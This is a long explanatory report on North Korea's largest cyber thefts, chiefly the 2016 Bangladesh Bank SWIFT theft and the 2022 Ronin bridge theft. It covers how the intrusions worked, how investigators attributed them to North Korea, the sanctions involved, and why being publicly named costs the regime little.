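# North Korea's largest cyber thefts and why being identified costs the regime so little

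## North Korea's hackers, the sanctions on the country and how digital money is stolen

The United States accuses North Korea of using state hackers to steal money, at first from banks and later from companies that hold cryptocurrency. US prosecutors allege that the hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, in February 2016. In 2022 thieves took more than $600 million from Ronin, a service that moved money in and out of a video game, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) confirmed that they were North Korean, as Blockworks noted in *FBI flags imminent sale of $40M in stolen crypto funds*. The FBI also blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from Bybit, an exchange where customers trade and store cryptocurrency, and more than $6 billion on 29 October 2026 from Binance, the largest such exchange.

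U.S. authorities have accused North Korea more quickly as the thefts have grown. Prosecutors published their charges over the Bangladesh Bank theft in September 2018, two and a half years after it happened, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The FBI named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), and two days after the Binance theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies the thefts, and in March 2026 its foreign ministry called such American claims "absurd slander", according to Financial Express's *What is TraderTraitor?* (2026).

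If the FBI is right, North Korea followed the Bybit theft with one four times as large, knowing that the United States had publicly blamed it for Bybit within a week. It is puzzling that being named seems to do the country so little harm.

### The hackers and their many names

The United States and its allies place the hackers in the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. According to Collins (2026), in *The Reconnaissance General Bureau*, the regime formed it in 2009 by merging the army's reconnaissance bureau with two ruling-party offices that ran infiltration and intelligence work abroad. The RGB is formally part of the army but reports directly to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. In September 2025 North Korea first mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau", which South Korea's unification ministry took to be the same agency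 with a larger intelligence role, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Most writing on the subject still uses the older name.

The names for hacking groups within the agency are confusing because each firm or government defines the groups for itself. Security researchers rarely see an organisation chart, so they give one label to attacks that share traces such as malicious programs, server addresses and email accounts.

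"Lazarus Group", the broadest label, is the common name for hackers whom the United States ties to North Korea's military intelligence agency, the RGB. Its scope varies by source. In 2019 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Lazarus and two sub-groups, Bluenoroff and Andariel (The Diplomat, *US Sanctions Three North Korean Entities Linked to Cyberattacks Theft*, 2019). The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in which eleven governments carry on the work of a disbanded UN panel of experts, uses the name more narrowly. Its report *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) applies it to four groups inside one RGB unit, the 110 Research Institute, and places Andariel in a different office. Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues found in *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023* (2023) that people who say "Lazarus" most often mean one group, TEMP.Hermit, which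 mainly spies.

APT38 is the name for the hackers who specialise in stealing money. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that stays inside a victim's network for a long time. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the RGB set up a team to steal cryptocurrency in 2016 or 2017, after other units had stolen from banks. Researchers called that team's activity APT38 or Bluenoroff, but the monitors now divide it between two groups, CryptoCore and TraderTraitor.

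TraderTraitor is the FBI's name for the activity behind the Bybit and Binance thefts. The name goes back to a 2022 US government warning about attacks on software developers and IT staff at cryptocurrency companies, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, said in the same article that the group includes some of the most experienced people from APT38. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026) estimate that it may have only a dozen or so members.

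Experts disagree on which unit did what. The monitoring team attributes the Bangladesh Bank theft to TEMP.Hermit, while Barnhart and colleagues attribute the thefts through bank transfer systems to APT38. They also suspect that operators from different groups work in the same place and perhaps at the same computers, which would make technical traces an unreliable way to tell the groups apart. For the same reason, the FBI's use of one name for Bybit and Binance does not establish that the same individuals carried out both, as International Business Times UK cautions in *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). None of these sources doubts, however, that the hackers work for North Korea.

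Prosecutors charged one alleged member, Park Jin Hyok, over the Bangladesh Bank theft, and his photograph is public. He worked for more than ten years as a programmer at Chosun Expo, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as a government front company with offices in China and North Korea. He and his colleagues wrote software for paying clients around the world, and prosecutors allege that the same group did the hacking.

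The regime starts looking for people like him while they are still in school. According to Collins, teachers recommend the brightest children for selective "No. 1" schools, where first-year computing includes 280 hours of the programming languages C# and C++. The best computer students go on to two Kumsong middle schools in Pyongyang, which teach hacking, and then to university. Moranbong College, founded in 1997, takes 30 students a year for a five-year course. They spend two years on military subjects and three on programming, intercepting communications, code-breaking and hacking. Most become army first lieutenants on the day they enter.

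These figures come largely from defectors and older Korean publications, so the hours and headcounts may be out of date, but the general picture is better supported. One of the governments in the monitoring team reports that Moranbong sends talented and often well-connected graduates to the RGB's cyber units. A team from Kim Chaek University of Technology, another feeder institution, came eighth in the 2019 International Collegiate Programming Contest, ahead of Cambridge (13th) and Harvard (21st).

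### What the United Nations banned

The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since the country's first nuclear test in 2006. For the first ten years, they mostly targeted weapons, luxury goods, and named people and companies. After further nuclear and missile tests in 2016 and 2017, the Council extended the sanctions to the ordinary trade that earned the country foreign currency.

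| Target | Main terms | Security Council resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Exports only for "livelihood" purposes from March 2016, an annual ceiling from November 2016, a complete ban from August 2017 | 2270, 2321, 2371 |
| Textiles | A ban on exports from September 2017 | 2375 |
| Labour | No new work permits for North Koreans abroad from September 2017; return of those already earning abroad by December 2019 | 2375, 2397 |
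| Oil | From 2018, a yearly import limit of 500,000 barrels of refined products and 4 million barrels of crude | 2375, 2397 |

Coal and textiles had been the country's two largest exports, and workers abroad handed much of their pay to the state. The oil limits don't reduce the state's income, but any oil above the limit has to come from smugglers, who also want to be paid in foreign currency. Hardly anyone outside the country accepts North Korea's own currency.

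The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team dates North Korea's turn to cryptocurrency theft to around 2017 and attributes it to tighter sanctions and a worsening economy. The timing fits, although the Bangladesh Bank theft took place in February 2016, a month before the earliest measure in the table. The regime had also smuggled cigarettes and forged US dollar bills long before that, according to The Straits Times. The trade bans therefore probably explain why stealing became so important to North Korea better than they explain why it started. The bans also never cut off all of the country's other income. The monitoring team counted between 1,000 and 1,500 North Korean IT workers in China in 2024 and 2025, years after the deadline for sending them home.

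### How a bank payment goes out

Banks send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network that holds no money. Suppose a central bank keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and wants to pay a supplier in Japan. One employee enters the instruction, and a second normally checks and releases it. The bank's SWIFT software then adds a cryptographic proof that the message comes from that bank. The Federal Reserve's systems check the proof. If it is valid and nothing else about the payment looks wrong, the Federal Reserve takes the money out of the account and sends it on.

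The proof shows only that an instruction came from the sending bank's system, not who entered it. An intruder who controls the right computers and has the employees' passwords can therefore send an instruction that passes every technical check in New York. Prosecutors allege that hackers did this at Bangladesh Bank. They say the hackers got into the network with deceptive emails, reached the computers connected to SWIFT and sent what the U.S. Department of Justice calls "fraudulently authenticated SWIFT messages". The money still has to travel through other banks, where people can question a payment, hold it or sometimes send it back.

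### Keys, wallets and bridges

Cryptocurrency takes most of those people out of the process. A blockchain is a ledger that records what each address, the equivalent of an account number, holds. Many computers keep identical copies of it. Whoever has an address's private key can spend from it. The key is a secret number, which for Bitcoin and Ethereum is 256 binary digits long. That gives about 10^77 possibilities, far too many to guess. The owner's software combines the key with the details of a transfer to make a digital signature, which the other computers can check without learning the key. If the signature is valid, the transfer goes through, and there is no bank clerk the victim can call to have it reversed.

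Some coins, however, are issued by companies that can block individual addresses. Tether and Circle, which issue coins pegged to the US dollar, can freeze coins this way. The thief can then no longer move them, but freezing alone does not return them to the victim.

A thief can therefore steal the key or get the owner's staff or systems to sign the wrong transfer. Binance says it has found no evidence that its private keys leaked, according to International Business Times UK. Its preliminary account is that the attacker may have used an engineer's laptop to get into its systems and submit unauthorised withdrawals.

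Exchanges guard against key theft partly by where they store the keys. A hot wallet's keys are stored on internet-connected systems so customers can withdraw at any hour. A cold wallet's keys are stored offline, and someone has to take part in person before money leaves it. Exchanges usually keep a working balance in hot wallets and most of the money in cold ones.

A further protection is the multisignature wallet, which releases funds only when a set number of key holders approve. A small firm might keep $1 million in a wallet that needs three approvals, with five employees holding one key each. To pay a $1,000 bill, one employee proposes the transfer, and it goes through once any three have signed. The firm can still reach its money if two employees lose their keys, and a thief who steals only two keys can't take any of it.

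The arithmetic holds only if the five keys are really separate and the signers know what they are signing. If three of the keys sit on the same company's servers, one break-in may be enough. A thief can also change what appears on the signers' screens, so that they see the $1,000 bill while the actual transfer sends him the whole million. Three honest people then approve it, and he doesn't need any keys. The thieves gathered enough keys at Ronin and deceived the signers at Bybit.

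Ronin's money was held in a bridge. Blockchains cannot send coins to one another directly, so a bridge locks assets on one chain and issues matching ones on another. A player who deposits 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, gets 10 matching tokens to use in the game and can later trade them back for the ether. The bridge's operators approve each release under a rule much like the three-out-of-five rule above. Bridges are attractive targets because they hold everyone's deposits in one pool. A thief who can produce enough approvals can empty the pool, leaving players unable to redeem their tokens.

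### What it means to be caught

People say that hackers "got caught" when the victim notices the money is gone, when investigators work out who took it, or when a government publicly names the thief. These events can be years apart, and none of them means that anyone has been arrested.

Attribution is the public naming of whoever carried out an operation, and it is official when a government does it. Investigators may know who was responsible well before they say so publicly. On 8 June 2018, US prosecutors filed their complaint charging Park with robbing a central bank, but they kept it sealed until 6 September. Private companies are often quicker. Within a day of the Binance theft, the cryptocurrency-tracing firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis attributed it to TraderTraitor, and the FBI followed on 31 October.

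Whether a thief keeps the money depends mostly on how soon the victim notices the theft. According to Help Net Security, Tether, Circle and others helped freeze close to $3 billion of the Binance funds within the first day, before the FBI had accused anyone. Whether the thief also has to worry about a government's accusation depends on what that government can still do to him.

A state accepts exposure when it goes ahead with an operation expecting to be detected and named. It might steal things other than money this way, such as the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given suitable hardware and software. Would North Korea, or a state in a similar position, steal the weights of the most advanced models, knowing it would soon be publicly identified?

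## Bangladesh Bank, 2016: 81 million dollars through the bank payment network

The theft from Bangladesh Bank was by far the smallest of the four, but the United States has published an unusual amount of evidence about it. In *Criminal Complaint* (2018), FBI special agent Nathan Shields laid out the case against Park Jin Hyok in a 172-page affidavit, a sworn statement used to seek an arrest warrant. *US Department of Justice Charges North Korean With 2014 Sony Hack* (The Diplomat, 2018) described the complaint as the most detailed official US account of North Korean hacking. Investigators had obtained about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts and had examined devices from the bank.

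### From a job application to the payment server

According to Shields, the hackers were looking up banks in Bangladesh online by 7 October 2014, sixteen months before the theft. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The sender, "Rasel Ahlam", said he was keen to work there and linked to his résumé. The hackers sent two more emails to ten recipients on 23 February. By the next day at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the file behind the link, and Shields thinks this may be how the hackers got in.

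In March 2015 the hackers put a backdoor on the bank's network, a program that lets an intruder come back later. It could copy files out and run other programs. Its traffic imitated TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing. Monitoring software generally can't read TLS, so many systems let it pass.

In May 2015 one or more accomplices opened accounts in the Philippines in the names of fictitious people to receive the money. The hackers kept looking for other ways in and other victims. In August they sent the same job application to staff at several more banks in Bangladesh.

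On 20 January 2016 the hackers installed a second backdoor, which researchers call NESTEGG. It ran in the computer's memory and left little on the hard drive, where investigators usually look. Shutting down a computer clears its memory, so NESTEGG copied its installer back to the drive at each shutdown and erased it afterwards.

Nine days later the hackers tried at least four times to log in to the server that handled the bank's SWIFT messages. In one attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange, though Bangladesh Bank had no such account. The hackers were also targeting that exchange, and Shields concludes that somebody running several break-ins at once had mixed up the victims.

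With access to the server, they could write payment orders that the bank's own system authenticated. They instructed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to send dollars from Bangladesh Bank's account there to the Philippines and Sri Lanka. In the orders, they used the real numbers of the accounts opened nine months earlier, along with the false names.

### 951 million dollars ordered, 81 million taken

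Shields writes that the attempted theft "approached $1 billion". He cites an April 2016 post by the defence and security company BAE Systems, whose title gives a more exact figure of $951 million. In the usual breakdown, the hackers sent thirty-five payment orders. The New York Fed blocked thirty, worth about $850 million, and paid five, worth $101 million. Of that $101 million, $20 million went towards Sri Lanka and $81 million to the Philippines.

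The payment to Sri Lanka failed because of a spelling mistake, according to The Financial Express' *CID submits draft chargesheet naming 64 individuals, entities* (2026). The hackers had written "Foundation" as "Fundation" or "Fandation". The newspaper reports that the banks relaying the payment stopped it, while Shields credits the bank that received it. All $20 million came back.

The same misspelling was probably not the direct reason New York blocked the other thirty orders, though many accounts say it was. New York had already sent the misspelled payment on, so the Fed's own checks had not stopped it. The error could have led to the block on the others only if another bank noticed it and raised the alarm in time. Authentication stopped none of the orders, because they really had come from Bangladesh Bank's system.

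Nobody stopped the $81 million in time. It went to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila. Shields writes that it then moved through other bank accounts, a money-transfer business and casino junkets, which are businesses that bring gamblers to a casino and handle their money. The thieves got away with about 8.5 per cent of the money they had tried to transfer.

A second theft in 2016 shows how much depended on the receiving banks. According to Shields, the same hackers took about $100 million from a bank in Africa, which he doesn't name, using much the same tools on its SWIFT server. They sent the money to accounts in several Asian countries, but the receiving banks returned it at the African bank's request. The hackers ended up with nothing, although the break-in itself was slightly more successful than the one that earned them $81 million in Manila.

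### How the thieves bought time

Bangladesh Bank kept two records of every SWIFT message, one in a database and one on paper, and the hackers tampered with both. They altered the SWIFT software as it ran so that it no longer prevented changes to the database, then used their own program to delete the false orders. Another program intercepted the copies being sent to the printer and changed them.

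The hackers had tailored these tools to this bank's practices. At a Vietnamese bank they broke into in late 2015, which stored its SWIFT records as PDF files, they replaced the PDF reader with malware. When an employee opened a record of a false payment, the malware edited the document before passing it to the real reader, so the employee saw nothing odd.

The thieves gained time from a weekend and a holiday. The theft is usually dated to 5 February 2016, a Friday, which is part of the weekend in Bangladesh. The following Monday was Lunar New Year, a holiday in the Philippines.

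| | Fri 5 Feb | Sat 6 Feb | Sun 7 Feb | Mon 8 Feb | Tue 9 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaka | Weekend | Weekend | Working day | Working day | Working day |
| New York | Working day | Weekend | Weekend | Working day | Working day |
| Manila | Working day | Weekend | Weekend | Holiday | Working day |

Tuesday was therefore the first day that offices in all three cities were open. An employee in Dhaka who found the problem on Sunday would have had trouble reaching anyone in New York, and even if they got through on Monday, the bank in Manila would still have been closed.

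The dates alone can't show that the thieves planned the timing, but they very likely checked the calendar. Shields reports that a few days before another attempted theft in 2016, someone using an account accessed from North Korea looked up the time zone of an intermediary bank.

The hackers do not seem to have expected the theft to stay secret for long. The New York Fed had its own record of every payment, so Bangladesh Bank was bound to find out. The hackers needed only enough time to move the money out of the first accounts. The program that deleted the database records had finished its work by 6 a.m. on Saturday 6 February, when they had scheduled it to be erased.

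The program failed to erase itself. Staff at Bangladesh Bank shut the server down on Friday, and when they restarted it on Saturday, the program didn't send the instruction that would have removed it, so investigators found it intact.

### The links to Sony and WannaCry

Private researchers began studying such leftovers long before any prosecutor spoke publicly. In May 2016, three months after the theft, BAE Systems published a post on who was behind it. Researchers came to attribute it to the Lazarus Group, a name they knew from an attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice describes that attack as retaliation for *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. The hackers stole confidential data and damaged thousands of Sony's computers.

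The 2018 complaint also covers a third operation, WannaCry. This was ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It spread on its own between computers in May 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, among many others. About 330 victims paid a little over $140,000 in total, so it failed as a way to raise money.

Some of the links between the three are email accounts that the hackers reused. One, in the name of "Watson Henny", had signed up for a file-sharing service at Sony, and by June 2015 its address book contained 37 addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The account that sent the first job applications to the bank had also stored contact details for two actors in *The Interview*.

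The malware also links the Bangladesh Bank theft to other attacks. It contained a function for deleting files beyond recovery, which filled a file with random data, replaced its name with random lowercase letters of the same length, and then deleted it. Investigators found nearly the same function in malware at the Vietnamese bank and in another piece of malware built on the same underlying code as a worm from Sony's network.

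A stranger clue was a table of 75 short codes, each standing for a method of encryption. When a browser opens a TLS connection, it sends the other computer a list of the methods it can use. The hackers' malware imitated this by choosing 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 codes at random from the table. But in the malware found at Sony, no other part of the program used the table. Shields infers that the programmers built their tools from a common library and included the table by accident. An early version of WannaCry contained the same table and did use it.

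The table ties Sony to WannaCry directly, but it ties Bangladesh Bank to WannaCry only through NESTEGG. A copy of NESTEGG from a bank in the Philippines contained the table, and Bangladesh Bank had NESTEGG too. Another link is a computer in Saudi Arabia that the hackers had taken over by 2015. They used its internet address to set up one of the email accounts that sent job applications to Bangladeshi banks. In 2017, malware that helped to spread WannaCry received commands from the same address.

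### Where North Korea comes in

The evidence that points to North Korea, rather than to a criminal gang from anywhere else, comes mostly from internet addresses assigned to the country. Email providers record the address from which someone logs in. The hackers usually connected through other people's computers or commercial relay services, but not always. Someone logged in from a North Korean address to an account that collected stolen passwords for them. Someone had also used the same device for that account, for "Watson Henny" and for one of the accounts behind the job applications.

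Another link came from a crash on one of the bank's computers on 27 January 2016. The computer saved part of its memory when an application failed, and the FBI found two web domains there that the hackers controlled. Whoever managed those domains used the same device to manage others, including some in the malware from the Philippine bank. Shields writes that the domains were controlled from North Korean IP addresses. In May 2017, the Russian security company Group-IB independently reported that attacks on banks were being directed from two North Korean IP addresses through three layers of relays. The FBI had already linked one of those addresses to the hackers.

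The hackers used a 24-character password to install NESTEGG at Bangladesh Bank. A foreign investigative agency told the FBI about a separate North Korean break-in in which the hackers had installed malware with a 23-character password, and the last 21 characters of the two passwords were identical. If somebody had picked each character at random from the letters and digits, the odds of such a match would be about one in 10^37. The password was not publicly available at the time of either break-in, so nobody could have copied it from a published report.

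### How strong the evidence is

Shields concedes that any one similarity in the malware might mean only that someone had shared or sold the code, so he relies on the number of similarities. That is a fair argument, although some similarities are weaker evidence than others. Researchers told the FBI that the deletion function appears only in tools linked to North Korea, and specifically to Lazarus, but this is somewhat circular because researchers decide what belongs to Lazarus partly by looking for shared code. The use of the same 1998 version of a Microsoft programming tool to build both the Bangladesh and WannaCry malware is even weaker evidence, as Shields acknowledges.

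The email accounts and logins are harder to dismiss because they don't depend on anyone's judgement about programming style. To frame North Korea, another group would have needed to send traffic from North Korean addresses for years, starting well before the theft, and to confine most of it to accounts that nobody could connect to the theft without a search warrant. There is no obvious reason for anyone to go to such trouble.

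The evidence against Park himself is weaker. Shields connects him to the hackers through email accounts that he used in his own name while working as a programmer in Dalian, China. One of these was the only account with permission to open an encrypted file belonging to "Kim Hyon Woo", a false name that the hackers used repeatedly. The people using the two accounts must therefore have shared a password. Shields concludes that Park was either "Kim Hyon Woo" or one of several people with access to the accounts in that name. He doesn't claim that Park wrote the payment orders, and he notes that other people may also have used Park's accounts.

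To secure a warrant, Shields's complaint also had to show only probable cause, which is much less than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. No defence lawyer has tested the evidence in court, and the Department of Justice notes that Park is presumed innocent.

It remains unproved who in North Korea ordered the theft, whether the money reached the country, and whether anyone at Bangladesh Bank helped. Shields argues that the regime must have approved the theft, since it allows few people onto the open internet and watches those it does. This is a sensible inference from defectors' accounts and published articles. His account of the money ends with the casino junkets in the Philippines. The emails explain how outsiders could have got in without help from anyone at the bank, but they don't rule out such help. BSS, in *Investigation report in BB reserve heist case on Nov 4* (2025), reported that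 the authorities believed a local network had assisted the hackers.

### The court cases

When prosecutors unsealed the complaint on 6 September 2018, the FBI added Park to its Cyber Most Wanted list, according to SecurityWeek, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and his employer. These penalties have very little effect on a man in North Korea. A grand jury charged him again in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), along with two other North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il.

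In the Philippines, a trial court convicted a former RCBC branch manager of money laundering in January 2019.

The case in Bangladesh has moved very slowly. Bangladesh Bank reported the theft to the police in Dhaka 39 days after it happened. In June 2026 the police Criminal Investigation Department said it had finished its investigation and sent the attorney general a draft charge sheet of nearly 10,000 pages for a legal opinion. According to The Financial Express, the draft names 64 suspects, including 36 from the Philippines, ten from Bangladesh, eight from Sri Lanka and two from North Korea. The Bangladeshis include Atiur Rahman, the central bank's governor at the time, and eight other current or former officials of the bank.

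The list is wide enough to cover everyone from the hackers to the people who moved the money, and the press reports don't explain what each suspect allegedly did. Naming officials of the bank doesn't contradict the FBI's account, since insiders could have helped North Korean hackers or failed in their duties. Dhaka Tribune's *BB Reserve Heist* (2026) goes further than the American evidence by describing Park as the leader of the Lazarus Group, whereas Shields presents him as one programmer in a larger team.

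Bangladesh has recovered little of the $81 million. According to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, the country had recovered $68,000 through RCBC, a Philippine bank, and about $14 million by other means, which leaves about $67 million missing. A court in Dhaka has ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC. Most of the stolen money left RCBC long ago, so the bank would have to pay out of its own funds, and a Bangladeshi court can't force it to do that without help from the Philippines.

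Despite the draft charge sheet, the police again failed to submit their investigation report to the court in Dhaka on 9 August 2026. The magistrate granted them a 97th extension, until 14 September, as The Daily Observer reported in *BB reserve heist report deferred for 97th time* (2026).

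## The Ronin bridge, 2022: 620 million dollars from a video game's payment system

By 2022 a small technology company could hold more money than the hackers had taken from any bank. Sky Mavis, a Vietnamese firm, launched the game Axie Infinity in 2018. Players collected cartoon creatures called Axies and battled one another for tokens they could sell for real money. Millions of people across Southeast Asia came to see the game as an economic lifeline, according to Fortune (2022). In November 2021, near its peak, it had 2.7 million daily users, who traded $214 million of its digital items a week, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto game* (2022).

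### Five signatures out of nine

Ethereum charges a fee for every transaction, which makes it poorly suited to a game with many small trades. Sky Mavis therefore ran the game on a sidechain called Ronin, a separate blockchain connected to Ethereum. Players sent ether and USDC, Circle's dollar-pegged coin, across the Ronin bridge and received matching tokens to use in the game.

Getting the money out was harder to arrange. Suppose a player hands back two tokens on Ronin and wants two ether on Ethereum. The ether is held in a smart contract, a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain, which cannot read data from other chains. *Count of Monte Crypto* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) describes the usual solution. Computers outside both blockchains detect the return of the tokens and sign a receipt for it. The contract then checks the signatures and releases the ether.

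Ronin's signers were nine validators, computers run by a few trusted operators, and the contract released the money once five had signed. Sky Mavis didn't require more signatures because some validators fell behind the chain or got stuck while catching up, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). If the contract had required eight, two stuck validators would have held up every withdrawal.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself.

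### A job offer and a forgotten permission

The hackers, who had posed as a job applicant in Bangladesh, apparently posed as an employer at Sky Mavis. According to The Block, people claiming to represent a fake company approached Sky Mavis staff in early 2022 and encouraged them to apply for jobs. A senior engineer went through several rounds of interviews and received an offer with very generous pay. The offer came as a PDF, and when the engineer downloaded it, spyware got into the company's systems.

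These details come from two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the matter, and Sky Mavis declined to comment on them. They fit the company's earlier post-mortem, *Back to Building*, which says that staff faced constant spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to the recipient) on social networks and that the attackers had compromised one employee, who had since left. The post-mortem doesn't mention a job offer.

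The thieves used that employee's access to reach the four Sky Mavis validators. They got the fifth signature from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that supports the game. (A DAO, or "decentralised autonomous organisation", usually makes decisions by a vote of its members.) In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked the DAO to help it process transactions free of charge. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which let the company sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list. In March 2022 the thieves used Sky Mavis's server for free transactions to obtain the DAO's signature.

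Sky Mavis is not quite consistent about whether the thieves had the DAO's key. In some places it says they hacked five private keys, and in others that they got the DAO's signature through the server, which they could have done without seeing the key. The contract would have released the funds either way. On 23 March 2022 the thieves forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC.

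### Nine keys and one break-in

If nine unconnected organisations had each run one validator, the thieves would have had to break into five of them. Sky Mavis held four keys, so two break-ins would have been enough, and the old permission reduced that to one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled hacker has a one-in-ten chance of breaking into any given organisation, and that breaking into one doesn't help with the next.

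| Who can sign | Fewest break-ins needed | Chance of getting five signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Nine organisations, one key each | Five | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Sky Mavis with four keys, five others with one each | Two | About 1 in 24 |
| The same, but Sky Mavis can also sign for the Axie DAO | One | About 1 in 10 |

The middle figure is the chance of breaking into Sky Mavis and at least one of the other five, 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 4 per cent. The real odds are unknown, and organisations in one small industry are never fully independent. But on these numbers, giving one company four keys had already made a theft about 46 times as likely before the allowlist was drawn up, and the forgotten permission then multiplied the risk by only about 2.5.

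*SoK* (2025), a review of bridge thefts, also treats Sky Mavis's control of four validators as a sign of weak security. A week after disclosing the theft, the company acknowledged that it might have cut corners in its hurry to attract users, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

Sky Mavis immediately raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. It also blamed the theft on the small number of validators, though adding more helps only if different people run them. By late April it had increased the number from nine to eleven, with a long-term goal of more than 100.

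Other bridges had even less protection. In June 2022 thieves took about $100 million from Horizon, a bridge between Ethereum and a blockchain called Harmony. They needed only two of its five keys, according to *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025).

### Six days without an alarm

Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft until 29 March, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, worth about $17 million. Smaller withdrawals had presumably still gone through, using ether left in the bridge or deposited since. The company halted the bridge and announced the theft the same day. It admitted in its post-mortem that it had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

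The thieves seem to have done little to delay the theft's discovery. At Bangladesh Bank, the hackers could delete database records and alter printouts because the bank kept both on its own premises. They couldn't do the same to Ethereum's ledger, which exists in thousands of copies around the world. Sky Mavis's published accounts don't mention any attempt to disguise the two withdrawals, which were on the public ledger from the moment they went through.

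A fairly simple check would have caught the theft. Apart from fees, a bridge should pay out exactly what people have paid in, so Liu and colleagues wrote a program that matches withdrawals with deposits and flags any that don't balance. Out of about 3 million Ronin transactions, it flagged two, both part of the theft. The researchers already knew which thefts the program had to find, but that doesn't explain why it raised no false alarms at Ronin. On the eleven bridges they studied, it would typically have raised at most one alert, or one batch of alerts, every few weeks.

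An alarm after the payment would not have brought the ether back, so Liu and colleagues also propose building the check into the bridge itself, so that it blocks any withdrawal with no matching deposit.

Reports of the theft's size vary partly because the price of ether rose during the six days. The Record's *US agency attributes $540 million Ronin hack to North Korean APT group* gives a figure of $540 million, which implies a price of just under $3,000 per ether, about the price on 23 March. By the day of the announcement, the same coins were worth about $615 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *$615M stolen from Ronin Network, the blockchain behind 'Axie Infinity' game* (2022). The FBI later put the theft at $620 million.

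### What the ledger shows and what it leaves out

Sky Mavis's first announcement linked to the address that had received the money, and the company pointed out that most of it was still there, which anyone with a web browser could check. Ethereum publicly records the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every transfer, so an investigator can start at the bridge and follow the ether as the thieves move it from one address to the next. Investigators had needed records from banks in several countries to follow the money stolen from Bangladesh Bank.

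Sky Mavis asked the tracing firm Chainalysis to watch the stolen funds. Chainalysis said the address had received $600 million in the March attack, as CyberScoop reported in *Treasury updates Lazarus Group sanctions with digital currency address*.

The ledger doesn't contain names, though. Anyone can create a private key and its address in a moment, without proof of identity. When ether moves from one address to another, the thief may have sold it to a stranger or moved it to another address of his own, and both look the same on the ledger.

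Investigators can use the ledger to prove that the ether came out of the Ronin bridge, but they need other evidence to prove that North Korea controls the address where it ended up. They might find malware at Sky Mavis that matches malware from earlier North Korean operations, or trace the accounts of the fake recruiters. If the thieves later send some of the ether to an exchange that checks customers' identities, the exchange may be able to supply a name.

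### The accusation of 14 April

On 14 April 2022, 16 days after Sky Mavis disclosed the theft, the FBI said it had confirmed that "Lazarus Group and APT38, cyber actors associated with the DPRK [North Korea]" were responsible, as UPI (2022) reported.

The Treasury made the same accusation by adding one Ethereum address to its existing sanctions entry for the Lazarus Group. Reporters could connect the address to the Ronin hack because Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions, had already labelled it as reportedly involved, according to The Block's *US government connects North Korean hacking group with last month's $600 million Ronin exploit* (2022).

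The FBI's short statement didn't explain how the bureau knew North Korea was responsible. John Demers, a former head of the US Justice Department's National Security Division, had called criminal charges "uniquely credible forms of attribution" because, he argued, prosecutors can prove them beyond a reasonable doubt using only unclassified, admissible evidence. The FBI's statement on Ronin did not have to meet that standard. Blockchain analysts outside the government also linked the theft to North Korea, according to *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026). The attribution is probably right, but the FBI published far less evidence for it than it had in the Bangladesh Bank case.

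The United States accused North Korea two and a half years after the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft and 22 days after the Ronin theft. The difference overstates the gain in speed, because the first accusation was a criminal complaint and the second was a press statement, which takes much less preparation. The United States also had more reason to hurry in 2022, because most of the money was still at a known address and officials could warn companies not to accept it.

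### What listing an address can do

The address held 147,753 ether, worth about $444 million, when the Treasury listed it, according to The Block. That was equal to 85 per cent of the ether the thieves had taken.

The Treasury had sanctioned Lazarus since 2019, which generally barred Americans from dealing with the group, including handling its money. Others who deal with it risk sanctions themselves, according to the entry in the Federal Register (2022). Once the address was listed, an exchange could set its systems to reject money from it and could no longer claim not to know whose money it was.

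But the listing did not freeze the ether, because ether, unlike USDC, has no issuer that could block the address. Within a week, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *North Korean Hackers Stole $620 Million Worth of Cryptocurrency, FBI Finds* (2022) that sanctioning the wallet alone was unlikely to stop the hackers from laundering the money or to deter them from stealing again.

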